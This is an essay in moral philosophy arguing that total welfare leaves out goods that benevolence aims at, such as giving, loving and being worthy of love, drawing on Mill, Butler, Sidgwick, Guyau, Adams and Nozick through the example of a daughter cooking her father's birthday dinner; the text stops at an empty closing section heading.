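# Whether a welfare-maximising objective can capture what people value: an argument against utilitarianism from the motives of benevolence

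## Utilitarianism, welfare and benevolence

Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare, counting everyone's welfare equally. Welfare is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Most objections to the view concern what it would permit, such as harming one person for the benefit of many. A less familiar objection starts from what people want when they care about others. Like utilitarians, they want others to fare well. But people who are fond of someone also seem to want to be the one who pleases that person, to have the person be worthy of love, and to love as well as be loved. If these further things are good in their own right, a world could contain the greatest possible total welfare and still lack some of what is good.

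### The claims inside utilitarianism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats classic utilitarianism as a combination of many distinct claims. Four of them are worth separating, because an argument against one may not apply to the others.

Consequentialism is the claim that only outcomes count. Chappell and his co-authors illustrate it with promises in *Types of Utilitarianism*. Breaking a promise usually does harm, and a consequentialist will usually oppose it for that reason. But she sees nothing wrong in the breaking itself, and she will break a promise if that is the only way to save a life.

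Welfarism is the further claim that welfare alone makes an outcome good. The economist Amartya Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, defines it as the view that one can judge the goodness of a state of affairs entirely by the goodness of the utilities in it ("utility" being the economist's word for welfare). If the same people exist in two outcomes and each is exactly as well off in both, a welfarist has to call the outcomes equally good, even if they differ in who did what for whom, whether anybody deserved what they got, or what sort of people they are. Many philosophers object to this. Some think inequality is bad even when it harms nobody. Others might think an evil man's punishment is good precisely because it is bad for him.

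Utilitarians then add the welfare up. If there are $n$ people and $w_i$ is the welfare of person $i$, the total is

$$W = w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n.$$

In the utilitarian sum, each person's welfare counts once and with the same weight, so raising five people's welfare by some amount counts five times as much as raising one person's by that amount. Relieving enough mild headaches can therefore outweigh saving a life.

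Sen objects to this step. Suppose a disabled man gets half as much welfare from any given income as a neighbour who is very easily pleased. Dividing a fixed income between them to maximise total welfare gives the neighbour the larger share, so the disabled man receives less income as well as getting less welfare from it. This is an objection to summing welfare, and someone who accepts it could remain a welfarist, for instance by judging each state of affairs by the welfare of its worst-off member. The argument from benevolence is an objection to welfarism itself, so replacing the sum with another formula would not answer it.

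Utilitarians disagree about how strictly to take the last element, the instruction to choose the greatest sum. In an example from *Types of Utilitarianism*, Sophie can save nobody, save 999 people at great personal sacrifice, or save 1,000 at an even greater sacrifice. The maximising form of the theory classes saving 999 as wrong, just as it does saving nobody. Many leading utilitarians now prefer a scalar form, which doesn't class acts as right or wrong but ranks them as better or worse by how much welfare they produce. This disagreement matters little to the argument from benevolence, since both forms rank Sophie's options only by $W$.

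### What makes a life go well

Philosophers disagree about what welfare consists in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the standard division into hedonist, desire and objective list theories. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* traces this division to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and argues for a more expansive one, but the three categories are enough for now.

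On a hedonist theory, welfare is the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. A man who enjoys his retirement party is better off for it, and his colleagues' secret dislike of him doesn't reduce his welfare if it never affects how he feels. On a desire theory, a life goes better the more of what the person wants comes about. In the usual version, the desire only has to come true, and the person need not feel anything. If a botanist wants the orchid she spent years protecting to survive, and it does, her life has gone better in that respect even if she has moved abroad and never finds out. On an objective list theory, some things, commonly including friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. A woman who learns the truth about her family's past is in one way better off, even if she had no desire to know and the truth makes her miserable.

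Hedonism lets a utilitarian count only experiences towards total welfare, whereas a desire theory lets them count the fulfilment of any wish, presumably including a wish to do something for somebody else. A desire theorist could therefore accommodate the argument from benevolence within utilitarianism instead of resisting it.

### Ana, Ben and the caterer

Ana wants to cook her father, Ben, a birthday meal. A caterer could deliver one that he would enjoy as much. Real fathers often enjoy a meal more when a daughter has cooked it, but stipulate that away: count everything Ben will feel, including any pleasure he takes in who made the food, and the two evenings come out level for him. Ana would still, very likely, rather cook. (Her own enjoyment may differ between the two evenings, and what that does to the total is a matter of arithmetic that can wait.)

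Ana might have either of two aims. "That Ben have a good birthday dinner" is agent-neutral, because it is the same aim whoever has it. Ana, the caterer and Ben's neighbour can all share it, and if the caterer provides a good dinner, all three get what they wanted. "That I cook for my father" is agent-relative, because it refers back to whoever has it. Ana's friend Carla might put her own aim in the same words, but it would be a different aim, and cooking for Carla's father would do nothing to fulfil Ana's. Utilitarians give everyone a single agent-neutral aim, to maximise $W$, so Ana's cooking matters to them only through its effect on that sum.

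Ana's desire to cook is also self-referential, meaning that its object includes Ana. This does not make it selfish. Robert Adams (1998), in *Self-Love and the Vices of Self-Preference*, points out that many ordinary motives are self-referential in this way, such as wanting one's marriage to last, wanting to be a good parent to a particular child, and even wanting to act rightly oneself. He thinks such motives probably enter into almost everything we do.

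One of his examples is close to Ana's. A father is going to shoot baskets with his daughter Susie, and he wants them to play together, both having fun and both doing their best. In one version, he thinks mostly about what a good father he is being and forgets to ask what she did at school. In another, he thinks mostly about how good she is getting and remembers to ask. He wants the same thing in both versions. The first father is self-centred because of where his attention goes, which nobody could infer just from the fact that his aim includes himself. Similarly, Ana may be picturing the compliments, or she may be trying to remember whether Ben likes fennel, and "I want to cook for him" fits either. Adams (1980), in *Pure Love*, had already distinguished self-interest, the desire for one's own good for its own sake, from other sorts of self-concern.

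### Benevolence and the pleasure it brings

Benevolence is wanting another's good for that person's sake. The English bishop Joseph Butler, in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726), calls it "an affection to the good of our fellow creatures". The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, describes it as a desire "to do good to others for their sake". On Butler's wording, Ana wants Ben's good however it comes about, whereas on Sidgwick's she wants to do him good herself. The difference usually has no practical effect, because the person who wants the good is also the one best placed to bring it about, but it matters a great deal in the caterer example. Probably neither man meant to take a side, since Butler says later in the same sermon that benevolence is gratified when one's own endeavour to promote others' good succeeds.

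Benevolence also depends on wants that are not altruistic, because a perfect altruist can get what he wants only if someone else has such wants. If Ana wanted only what Ben wanted, and Ben only what Ana wanted, they would never decide on a dish. Richard Moran (2025) takes the point from the political philosopher John Rawls in *Self-Love, Egoism, and the Distinctness of Persons*.

An old objection holds that benevolence does not exist because all desire is for one's own pleasure. On this view, Ana cooks for the pleasure of cooking or being thanked, and Ben is a means to that pleasure. Butler replies that eating food gives more pleasure than swallowing a stone only because we have an appetite for food and none for stones. The pleasure of eating therefore depends on a prior desire for food. More generally, Butler argues that happiness consists in getting the particular things one wants, so a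 person who wanted only to be happy would want nothing that could make them happy.

Butler grants that Ana's desires are her own and that she gratifies herself in fulfilling them. But if that is enough to make an act one of self-love, then every act is one, and we need new words to distinguish a man who coolly works out his own advantage from a man who ruins himself for a friend. Moran traces the mistake to confusing the subject of a desire (whose it is) with its object (what it is a desire for), which the word "satisfaction" makes easy. A desire is satisfied when its object comes about, but satisfying a person takes a feeling, which may not follow, as when people get the fame they wanted and find it empty. Ana gets what she wanted if she cooks the meal, but it doesn't follow that she wanted to feel satisfied.

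Sidgwick thought that Butler had overstated his case. Many pleasures, such as pleasant smells and sights, arrive without any earlier desire, so there could in principle be a creature that wanted only pleasures of that kind. He still held that people are not such creatures, because desires for pleasure and desires for other things lead them to act differently. Hunger is an impulse to eat. The gourmand also desires the pleasure of eating, which leads him to whet his hunger or hold it back to prolong the meal. Pity is similar. The easiest way to end the pain we feel at another's suffering is often to think about something else, and we sometimes feel an impulse to do so that is distinct from the impulse to help.

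All of this rests on introspection. An opponent can still fall back on the claim that pleasure is always the unconscious aim, which Sidgwick admitted is difficult to disprove. Butler's argument therefore shows less than he hoped. It does show that the pleasure Ana expects from cooking is no evidence that pleasure is her aim, since she would expect it just as much if she wanted to do something for Ben.

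Sidgwick further concluded that the impulse towards pleasure, "if too predominant, defeats its own aim", which he called the fundamental paradox of hedonism. A player may start a game for the excitement, with no particular wish to win. But she has to start wanting to win to get the excitement, and she never quite does if she keeps her mind on her own enjoyment. In his view, the pleasures of kindness work the same way. A man may take up good works for the pleasure, but he doesn't get much of it until he wants other people's good for their sake, and that desire is genuine even if he began selfishly.

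Sidgwick thought the paradox was scarcely visible in passive pleasures of the senses. Even for other pleasures, he concluded that the pursuit of pleasure is "practically self-limiting" and not futile, since a sensible hedonist can put pleasure out of mind for a while. He thought most people do this without trying, by alternating between the desire for pleasure and desires for other things. The paradox does not by itself count against utilitarianism either, because $W$ may also be highest when people mostly aim at things other than $W$.

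### The three claims

The argument from benevolence, then, does not depend on people being selfish. If it did, Butler's reply would be a reply to it as well. It concerns people at their most generous, and it has three premises about them:

- The giving claim: benevolent people want to please others through their own action, and not only that others be pleased.
- The lovability claim: benevolent people want others to be worthy of love, and not only content.
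- The loving claim: people want to love, and not only to be loved or to have the pleasures of love.

In the birthday example, Ana wants to cook for Ben herself. She also wants him to merit her affection, not merely to be cheerful and well fed. And she wants to love him, which is more than wanting his love or the warm feelings that come with loving him.

Ana's wishes to give and to love refer to herself, so they are agent-relative, and a utilitarian may try to treat them as facts about her welfare. Her wish that Ben be worthy of love does not refer to her, and his neighbour could have the same wish. It is therefore agent-neutral, as utilitarians require. It is awkward for them only because it concerns something other than how well Ben's life goes for him, unless they count being worthy of love among the things that make a life go well.

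So far these are claims about what people want, and people can want things that are not good. John Stuart Mill faced the same problem in defending utilitarianism, which he tried to prove by inferring what is desirable from what people desire.

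## The argument from what benevolence wants to what is good

The argument from benevolence makes the same kind of inference as Mill's, from what people want to what is good. It has four steps:

1. Benevolent people want certain things for their own sake: to please others through their own action, to have others be worthy of love, and to love as well as be loved.
2. If people want something for its own sake, and still want it on reflection, that is evidence that it is good.
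3. Two outcomes can contain the same total pleasure and yet differ in these things.
4. So total pleasure leaves out something good.

Step 3 is the safest. Ben enjoys his birthday dinner equally whether Ana or the caterer cooks it. Ana would probably enjoy the evening less if the caterer cooked, but suppose an old friend rings her that evening and the pleasure of the call exactly makes up for the loss. The two evenings then contain the same total pleasure, but Ana cooks for her father on only one of them. A hedonist has no reason to deny that this could happen, since he thinks pleasures from different sources can add up to the same amount.

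Step 1 is a psychological claim, and some experiments bear on it. Most of the philosophical dispute is about step 2. Because evidence can mislead, the first three steps support only the conclusion that there is a reason to think total pleasure leaves out something good. Step 4 requires the further premise that nothing outweighs that reason.

This version of the argument is a reconstruction that combines claims by different authors. The giving claim draws on Sidgwick's definition of benevolence as a desire to do good to others, and on Adams's point that generous motives often include the person who has them. The lovability claim draws on the German philosopher Max Scheler, who distinguishes love from fellow-feeling in *The Nature of Sympathy*. If Ben took pleasure in tormenting someone, Ana would regret it because she loves him. Someone who merely shared Ben's feelings might share that pleasure,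 since fellow-feeling, on Scheler's view, does not depend on the value of its object.

The French philosopher Jean-Marie Guyau comes nearest to combining the claims. His *La Morale anglaise contemporaine* (1879) sets out the case for and against the British utilitarians. In the conclusion to the second edition (1885), he suggests that the best of humanity want above all to do good in the full sense, which takes good will as well as agreeable consequences. He adds that life would at times be unbearable to someone fully convinced that he could want nothing disinterestedly and therefore could love nothing, and that the hope of pleasure would not make up for this. These are roughly the giving claim and the loving claim, although acting from good will isn't quite the same as being the one who pleases somebody. Guyau also attributes some of this to an "idealist" opponent of the utilitarians, so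 it is hard to tell how much of it he believed himself. He doesn't mention wanting others to be worthy of love in that conclusion.

### Mill's proof

Step 2 is very close to a premise of Mill's. In chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism* (1861), he says that ultimate ends can't be proved in the ordinary sense, but that we can appeal to experience to show that something is desirable as an end. He argues that the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and that likewise the "sole evidence" that anything is desirable is that people desire it. Since each person desires his own happiness, Mill concludes that each person's happiness is a good to that person and that the general happiness is a good to the aggregate of all persons.

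This only shows that happiness is one of the goods. Mill sees that, by the same rule, he must also show that people never desire anything else, and he admits that they seem to desire other things. They desire virtue, for example, "no less really than pleasure and the absence of pain".

The argument from benevolence relies on this admission. If desire is evidence, then Ana's desire to cook for Ben is evidence just as her desire to be happy is. Fewer people may have the first desire, but Mill grants that the desire for virtue is also less universal than the desire for happiness, and he still calls it an equally authentic fact.

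Mill answers by counting such things as parts of happiness. People want music and health for themselves, he points out, and not as means to some further thing called happiness. Virtue can also become a part of happiness. People originally want it because it leads to pleasure and protects them from pain, but they come to associate it so strongly with these effects that they want it for itself, as part of their happiness. Mill concludes that people desire nothing except happiness. Presumably he would treat Ana's wish to cook in the same way.

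Whether this works depends on what happiness is. Mill defines it as pleasure and the absence of pain. On that definition, cooking for Ben is not part of Ana's happiness, though the pleasure of knowing that she has cooked for him may be. Mill claims that people who want virtue for its own sake want it because being conscious of having it is a pleasure, or being conscious of lacking it is a pain. But Butler objected to this inference. If the pleasure were what Ana wanted, a convincing false memory of cooking would suit her just as well. Mill could instead let happiness include whatever people want for its own sake, including cooking. It would then be true by definition that people want only happiness, and happiness would no longer be a quantity of pleasure.

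Mill thought observation should settle the matter, and he expected honest self-examination to show that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are two names for one fact. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore explains how someone could come to think so in the chapter on hedonism in *Principia Ethica* (1903). Suppose Moore wants a glass of port. The thought of drinking it gives him pleasure now, and that pleasure helps to cause the desire. But he desires the port, not the pleasure. Moore is willing to grant that pleasure is always at least part of the cause of a desire, and this does not weaken step 1. Ana may find the thought of cooking pleasant, and want to cook partly because of that, without wanting the pleasure.

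### Can desire be evidence of what is good?

Moore's better-known objection is to the start of Mill's proof. "Visible" means "able to be seen", but the desirable is what people ought to desire, just as the detestable is what they ought to detest. The fact that people desire something shows only that they can desire it, not that they should. Some desires are bad, and Mill himself writes as if some objects of desire were better and nobler than others.

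Guyau had made much the same objection more than twenty years earlier. Saltel (2018), in *Une critique naturaliste de l'utilitarisme*, quotes it from the 1879 edition. Guyau argues that the fact that a thing is so shows that it is possible, but not that it ought to be so. On this view, Mill has shown only that people can take happiness as their goal, as they can also take wealth, power, health or even duty. Guyau adds that Mill needs two generalisations from experience: that everyone desires happiness, and that everyone desires nothing else. To support the second, utilitarians look for a hidden desire for happiness beneath people's apparent desires for other things. Guyau thinks they show at most that someone could be selfish while believing himself disinterested, which is far from showing that everyone is. Saltel thinks Guyau is not entirely fair to Mill, who does at least try to show that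 the other goals reduce to happiness.

These objections defeat Mill's argument if he meant that "good" simply means "what people desire". They are weaker against step 2, which treats desire only as evidence of what is good. A witness's memory that a shop was open did not make it open, but it is some reason to believe that it was. Moore's point about bad desires still has some force, because reflection will remove only a few of them, such as those people drop when they calm down or learn more. A spiteful man may reflect for years and still want his neighbour's roses to die. A defender of step 2 has to treat his desire as weak evidence, outweighed by other evidence, including the fact that almost nobody else wants such a thing on reflection.

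If the objections succeed anyway and step 2 must be dropped, a utilitarian who relied on Mill's proof gains nothing, because she has lost her evidence that happiness is good. She could instead follow Sidgwick, who according to Moore was the only hedonist to see clearly that the claim that pleasure alone is good must rest on intuition. But her opponents can appeal to intuition too. Someone who compares Ana's two evenings may simply judge that the one on which she cooks contains something good that the other lacks.

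Mill's remarks on money raise a more troublesome objection. He thinks money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles. Yet people who have long associated money with what it buys may come to want it for itself, and may keep piling it up after they lose interest in spending it. Nobody takes a miser's desire as evidence that coins are good in themselves. If Ana's wish to cook grew out of years in which cooking for people was the way to please them, it too may have outlived its reason. The fact that she still wants to cook when the caterer would please Ben just as much may not be evidence of what is good.

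Some misers are quite reflective, so we can't trust Ana's wish over the miser's just because hers survives reflection. Mill can also explain why people admire Ana and not the miser, since those who love virtue are a blessing to everyone around them, whereas the love of money often makes people a nuisance. Giving may still be good in itself, because a desire can begin as a habit and still be a desire for something good. But anyone who relies on step 2 needs a reason to trust Ana's desire more than the miser's, and its usefulness to others doesn't help the argument.

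### Guyau's alternative

Guyau thought that the utilitarians had misunderstood desire. In the 1885 edition, he distinguishes the pleasures of particular activities, such as eating and drinking, from the pleasure of being active at all. Living things have a store of energy that they tend to spend. If something obstructs it, the energy turns into desire or aversion, and satisfying the desire brings pleasure. It doesn't follow that they act for the pleasure, which accompanies their activity much more than it prompts it. Guyau adds that the richest life is also the one most inclined to spend itself on others, to share itself and to some extent to sacrifice itself. Ansell-Pearson (2015), in *Beyond Obligation?*, quotes him elsewhere as placing generosity at the base of all human morality.

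On this view Ana cooks because she has time, skill and affection to spare, and she would find it a strain not to use them. If Guyau is right, step 1 becomes easier to believe. Wanting to give would be a normal part of being alive, and nobody would need to explain it as a roundabout way of seeking pleasure. (The picture of energy building up and seeking an outlet belongs to the psychology of his day, though the claim that people enjoy acting, and don't act only in order to enjoy, could survive without it.)

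Guyau's account does much less for step 2. Ansell-Pearson and Testa (2024) report in *Jean-Marie Guyau on Morality and Life* that Moore accused Guyau of the same fallacy he had found in Mill. Guyau compares the science of conduct to working out a marksman's target from the holes in the card, but they argue that he never thought people could learn from such facts which ends to pursue. This reading may well clear him of the fallacy, but it leaves him with an explanation of why people want to give and no argument that giving is good, since somebody with energy to spare could just as easily use it to pursue a feud.

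### Mill's crisis

Mill's own life seems to offer some support for the giving claim. He recounts in his *Autobiography* that from the age of fifteen his object in life was "to be a reformer of the world", and that he congratulated himself on having chosen an aim in which there would always be more progress to make. In the autumn of 1826, when he was twenty, he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the changes in institutions and opinions he looked forward to could happen at that instant. His answer was "No!", and he felt that he had nothing left to live for.

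One can read this as Mill's discovery that he had wanted to improve the world, not merely for it to be better. Instant success would have left him with nothing to do. His recovery fits this reading, because it began with a scene of someone giving himself to others. Within about six months, he was reading the memoirs of the French writer Marmontel when he reached the passage where Marmontel, still a boy, has just lost his father and suddenly feels that he will be everything to his family and make up for all they have lost. The passage moved Mill to tears, and from then on he began to feel better.

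But other explanations fit the episode at least as well. Mill writes that he was in "a dull state of nerves" when he asked himself the question, and that things he normally enjoyed had become insipid. Someone in that condition might answer "No!" whatever he was offered. Mill thought his education had trained him to analyse his feelings until they wore away, leaving him no more interested in vanity and ambition than in the general good. *John Stuart Mill, the Autobiography, and the Paradox of Happiness* instead connects the "No!" with discomfort at having to examine one's emotional state. Kinzer (2007), in *J.S. Mill Revisited*, counts the causes and nature of the crisis among the controversial questions about Mill's life.

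Mill also asked the wrong question for this purpose. He asked whether the reforms would make him happy, but people can think an outcome very good without expecting to be happy about it. He reports that he never stopped believing that happiness is the end of life, and gave up only aiming at it directly. Wordsworth, as well as Marmontel, helped him recover. Mill began reading Wordsworth in the autumn of 1828, and the poems showed him a source of joy that everyone could share and that "had no connexion with struggle or imperfection". If the trouble had been that a perfect world would leave him nothing to contribute, tranquil contemplation would have been an odd remedy. The crisis is consistent with the giving claim, but it is weak evidence, because it is one unhappy young man's experience, which he described long afterwards.

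### If everyone's good is to give

During his crisis, Mill worried that once reformers had succeeded and everyone was free and comfortable, the pleasures of life might stop being pleasures. Benevolence raises a similar worry, because if each person's good is to give to others, it is unclear what there is to give.

Suppose that the only good thing in anyone's life is giving good things to others. Ana wants to give Ben something good. It can't be a dinner, because on this supposition neither dinners nor the enjoyment of them is good. She can only give him an opportunity to give something good to somebody else, perhaps Carla. But Ben can only give Carla the same kind of opportunity. The chain goes on for ever or comes back to Ana, and nobody in it receives anything worth having except the chance to pass it on.

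Rawls raises the same difficulty for desires when he remarks that perfect altruists can't get what they want unless somebody wants something for himself. Mill makes a similar point about virtue when he reports the utilitarian view that actions and dispositions are virtuous only because they promote some end other than virtue. Guyau thought doing one's duty for duty's sake was circular in the same way. As Ansell-Pearson recounts, he compared it to the labour of prisoners in English jails, who had to turn a handle for no purpose except turning it.

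So generosity cannot replace welfare as the only good, because nothing would be worth giving unless something else were good. The obvious candidates include the pleasure and relief from pain that utilitarians care about.

It doesn't follow that giving is no good at all. A translation needs an original, and its quality depends partly on whether the original is worth reading, but nobody infers that translations have no merit of their own. The regress stops once the chain includes an enjoyable dinner. Ben's enjoyment is good, and Ana's giving it to him may be a second good. All the value of the giving could come from the dinner, as a utilitarian may insist, but the regress gives no reason to think so, since it would arise whether or not giving something good was good in its own right. We can test this by holding Ben's enjoyment fixed and changing who provides it, as in the two evenings.

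A parallel regress arises for love if loving is the only good and people are worthy of love only because they love others. The answer is also parallel, since people can be worthy of love for their courage or sense of humour as well.

### Four conclusions

People could draw at least four conclusions from the argument, and each needs a different extra premise.

The most modest conclusion is that pleasure is not the only good. This is step 4 without the reservation about evidence, so the only extra premise is that nothing outweighs the evidence in step 2. Any one of the three claims would be enough to support it. It counts against hedonists like Mill, but utilitarians who hold a desire theory or an objective list theory of welfare can accept it, since they never thought pleasure was the only good.

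To conclude that welfarism is false, the critic must add that these further things are good in some way other than by making somebody's life go better. On a desire theory, Ana is better off because she got what she wanted, so the two evenings differ in welfare even though they contain equal pleasure. The critic must therefore show that the good of Ana's cooking is more than a benefit to Ana. Even then, the critic need not abandon consequentialism. *Mill's Utilitarianism* (1985), an essay in Mill's *Collected Works*, points out that Mill relies on the unstated premise that people should always do whatever would have the most desirable consequences. The critic can accept this premise and count more kinds of consequences as desirable than Mill did.

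A third conclusion is that some value is agent-relative, so that Ana has a reason to cook for Ben that nobody else shares. Suppose that on her way there she meets two strangers whose car has broken down, each of whom was going to cook for a parent. If she drives them, their two dinners will go ahead and hers won't, but all the parents will enjoy their evenings equally either way. If children's cooking for their parents is good from everyone's point of view, she should drive the strangers, since two such dinners are better than one. Defending her choice to go on to Ben's requires the premise that her giving has value for her in particular. Steps 1 to 4 don't supply that premise, because a wish that refers to Ana might still be evidence of something that is good whoever does it. If Mill's move from each person's happiness to the general happiness worked, it would also lead the critic to treat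 each person's giving as a good for everyone. The lovability claim doesn't support the premise either, since Ana's wish that Ben be worthy of love is already agent-neutral.

The last conclusion is that nobody could live by utilitarianism as a motive. It doesn't depend on step 2, because it isn't about what is good. It depends on step 1 and the premise that a person who did everything for the sake of the greatest total could not also want to give and to love for their own sake, which is roughly the charge Michael Stocker made against modern ethical theories in 1976. Mill could accept all of this. He held that people's minds are in the state most conducive to the general happiness only if they love virtue for itself, even when it does not produce its usual benefits. The conclusion is an objection to utilitarianism as a standard of right action only if such a standard must also serve as a motive.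 Mill denied this and accused his critics of confusing the rule of action with its motive. Moore replied that Mill had no right to the distinction, because if whatever people desire is good, their motives already supply the rule. But that follows only if desire settles what is good. If desire is merely evidence of what is good, the right rule can differ from people's motives, and Mill is consistent.

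## Wanting to be the one who gives

When Ana wants to cook for Ben, she usually has three desires that are easy to confuse. She wants Ben to be pleased, she wants to please him herself, and she may also want to enjoy having pleased him. On an ordinary birthday she gets all three, so we can't tell from her behaviour which of them mattered to her.

Two tests separate them. In the substitution test, someone else does the thing just as well. If the caterer cooks, Ben is pleased, but Ana hasn't pleased him. In the ignorance test, the giver never learns the result. Suppose Ana leaves a stew in Ben's freezer and goes to Antarctica for a year, where no news can reach her. Ben eats the stew on his birthday and enjoys it. Ana has pleased him, but she never enjoys knowing it. Some people are in this position in real life. *The Four Loves* (Lewis, 1960) gives as its typical example of "Gift-love" a man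 who works and saves for his family's future well-being, which he will die without seeing.

| What happens | Is Ben pleased? | Has Ana pleased him? | Does Ana enjoy the thought that she has? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana cooks and watches him eat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The caterer cooks | Yes | No | No |
| Ana cooks and never hears about it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ana cooks, Ben hates it, and he politely lies | No | No | Yes |

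The three wishes are therefore different, because different events fulfil them, but this doesn't tell us which one Ana has. If she would rather cook than call the caterer, she cares about something besides Ben's pleasure, though that could be her own pleasure. Combining the tests narrows it down. Suppose Ana is leaving for Antarctica whatever happens. She can spend her last free afternoon cooking the stew, or she can watch a film she would enjoy exactly as much and let the caterer stock the freezer. Ben will be equally pleased either way, and she will never hear about it. If she would still rather cook, neither Ben's pleasure nor her own explains why.

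Many people would probably cook, but people are unreliable about what they would do in imaginary situations. Experiments on "warm glow", the economists' name for the benefit a giver gets from having given, are a better guide to how common such preferences are.

### Benefactors and lovers

Aristotle discusses something close to the giving claim in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (Book IX, chapter 7). He observes that benefactors seem to love the people they have helped more than those people love them, which is odd, since the recipients have more to be thankful for. He explains this by comparing benefactors to craftsmen, and above all to poets, who dote on their poems as if they were children. He reasons that we exist by being active, and that what we have made is in a way ourselves in action, so we love it because we love existing. He adds that people care more about what took them effort, and giving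 takes more effort than receiving. He rejects the comparison he says most people make, to creditors who want their debtors to stay alive to repay them, because creditors have no affection for their debtors, whereas benefactors love the people they have helped even when they can expect nothing back.

This explains why people become fond of those they have helped, whereas the giving claim is about people who want to help someone they are already fond of. Still, if Aristotle is right, givers get something from giving that has nothing to do with repayment, and Ana would miss it if the caterer cooked. The comparison with poets is also a little worrying, because a poet loves a poem as his own work, and a daughter who loved her father in that way would have misunderstood what he is.

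The British philosopher Bernard Williams, in an early essay on egoism, sorted desires by whether a person needs the word "I" to state what they want. Ana needs it to state her wish to please Ben, yet that wish isn't selfish. A vandal may want the cathedral windows smashed, no matter by whom. He can state that wish without using "I", but it isn't at all altruistic.

Adams argues that love in particular involves wishes that mention the self. His paper on pure love approaches the subject through François Fénelon, a French archbishop whose views Pope Innocent XII condemned in 1699. Fénelon held that someone who loved God perfectly would want nothing for its own sake except that God's will be done. She would want her own salvation only because God willed it. If God willed her eternal misery instead (which Fénelon thought impossible), she would accept that. In what she wished for, she would treat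 herself as just another person, special only as the one agent she could directly control. Adams remarks that the most stringent form of utilitarianism treats the self the same way.

Fénelon could not consistently hold that the soul should want only that God's will be done. Such a soul should also be willing to hate God if God willed that, a suggestion Fénelon called blasphemous. He couldn't dismiss it merely because God would never will such a thing, since he had allowed the equally impossible supposition about eternal misery. Adams concludes that Fénelon must have thought the soul should want to love God partly as an end in itself. If that wish came only from an impersonal wish that as many people as possible love God, the soul should be ready to hate God if its hatred would lead more people to love him. Adams is sure that Fénelon would have refused that too.

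Adams thinks human love has the same structure. A couple may badly want to be together even though neither believes it will do either of them any good. They want the relationship for its own sake, which Adams regards as a third kind of desire, neither self-interested nor altruistic nor a mixture of the two. In one form of this desire, the lover wants to be the one who serves the beloved, "or at least one of those who do", and particularly wants not to be the one who causes harm or displeasure.

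This supports the giving claim for lovers, but Adams denies it for people who are merely benevolent. A benevolent person, he says, need not care who promotes the other's well-being as long as somebody does. This is Butler's notion of benevolence, not Sidgwick's, and it seems right for strangers. Someone who sends money to a hospital abroad may be delighted if the government there decides to pay for everything, and it would be strange if she felt she had lost something. But someone whose mother is in the hospital may well want to help her personally, however good the nurses are.

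The giving claim is therefore most plausible when it is about people who are fond of someone. The argument from benevolence can still work with this restriction, because its conclusion requires only one good that total pleasure leaves out. But the restriction changes the complaint against utilitarians, who may have described benevolence correctly and been wrong only in thinking that it is all there is to caring about people.

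Wanting to serve and wanting the other's good can also conflict, as Ana would find if the caterer were a much better cook. *Response to "Pure Love" by Robert Merrihew Adams* (1980) accepts that love always includes some self-concern but adds that the selfless and self-concerned strands conflict in all human love. It holds that both strands are good and neither is superior.

### Nozick's machines

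The most famous attempt to show that people want to do things, and not just to experience doing them, is a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974). In *The Experience Machine*, he supposes that neuropsychologists could stimulate your brain to give you any experiences you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your head, believing that you were really writing a great novel or making a friend. You could choose your experiences from a large library, two years' worth at a time. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life.

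Nozick thinks we would not plug into the experience machine. He says we want to do certain things, and in some cases we want the experience of doing them only because we first want to do them. Butler had made the same point about food. We also want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has floated in a tank for years is not kind or unkind, brave or cowardly. And many people want contact with a reality deeper than anything humans can build.

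If Ana plugged into Nozick's experience machine, she could feel the pleasure of having pleased Ben without actually pleasing him. If she refuses, she probably wants something besides experiences of her own, but she might just want Ben to get his dinner. Nozick tries to rule this out by supposing that other people can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to serve them. Ben could then plug in as well and experience the best birthday of his life.

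That supposition addresses the wish that others be served, but not the wish to serve them oneself. If Ben has everything he could want in his tank, Ana has nothing left to do for him, and she might mind that. Nozick's first reason, that we want to do things, could cover her complaint, although his own examples are mostly of things people do alone.

Nozick then imagines machines that would supply what the first one lacks. A transformation machine turns you into any sort of person you would like to be, as long as you are still you. He thinks nobody would use it to become admirable and then climb into the tank. Perhaps we want to make a difference to the world, so he imagines a result machine, which "produces in the world any result you would produce" and adds your contribution to anything you would have done jointly with others.

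Nozick gives the result machine only a few lines, and teachers have filled in the details differently. In *The Experience Machine*, from the University of Notre Dame course God and the Good Life, the machine produces the results of whatever you experience yourself doing in the tank. Florida International University's *Lecture Supplement on Robert Nozick's "The Experience Machine"* describes a single device that gives you the experiences, transforms you and brings about the appropriate results. In either version, Ana could float in a tank, experiencing herself chopping onions, while the dinner she would have cooked arrives on Ben's table.

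Nozick finds even this disturbing, because such machines live our lives for us. He suggests that we want to live, in the active sense of the verb, in contact with reality. Kraut (2024) restates the complaint as the claim that inside the experience machine we would be merely passive consumers of experience.

The result machine is a substitution test with a perfect substitute. Unlike the caterer, who might use too much salt, the machine would use exactly as much as Ana would have. This makes it the more relevant of the two machines for the giving claim, but it is also confusing because the dinner now depends on Ana. If she decides in her dream to add fennel, and fennel goes into the real pot, the machine starts to seem like a tool she is cooking with. A surgeon who operates through a robotic arm in another room has still operated on the patient, and perhaps Ana has still cooked for Ben, although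 she is mistaken about where she is.

Suppose instead that Ana is asleep, and the machine works out what she would have cooked and cooks it. Ana has not cooked anything, just as a novelist has not written a sequel if someone else correctly guesses what she would have put in it and writes it. If people object to this version but not to the one that follows Ana's decisions, that is good evidence that they want to do things themselves, not merely to have them done. If they object equally to both, something else may be bothering them, such as the deception or the tank. Nozick doesn't distinguish the two versions, so his remarks don't settle which explanation is right.

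In a later discussion from 1989, Nozick says that contact with reality is important whether or not we want it, and "that is why we desire it". He denies that the machine is defective because it fails to give us the contact we want. That explanation would make getting what we want the standard of a good life. If he is right, it makes sense to treat desires as evidence of what is good, since at least some of them are responses to it. But a miser could also say that he desires his coins because they are important, so someone who finds the miser unconvincing will want more than Nozick's assurance.

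### Do people just prefer the life they have?

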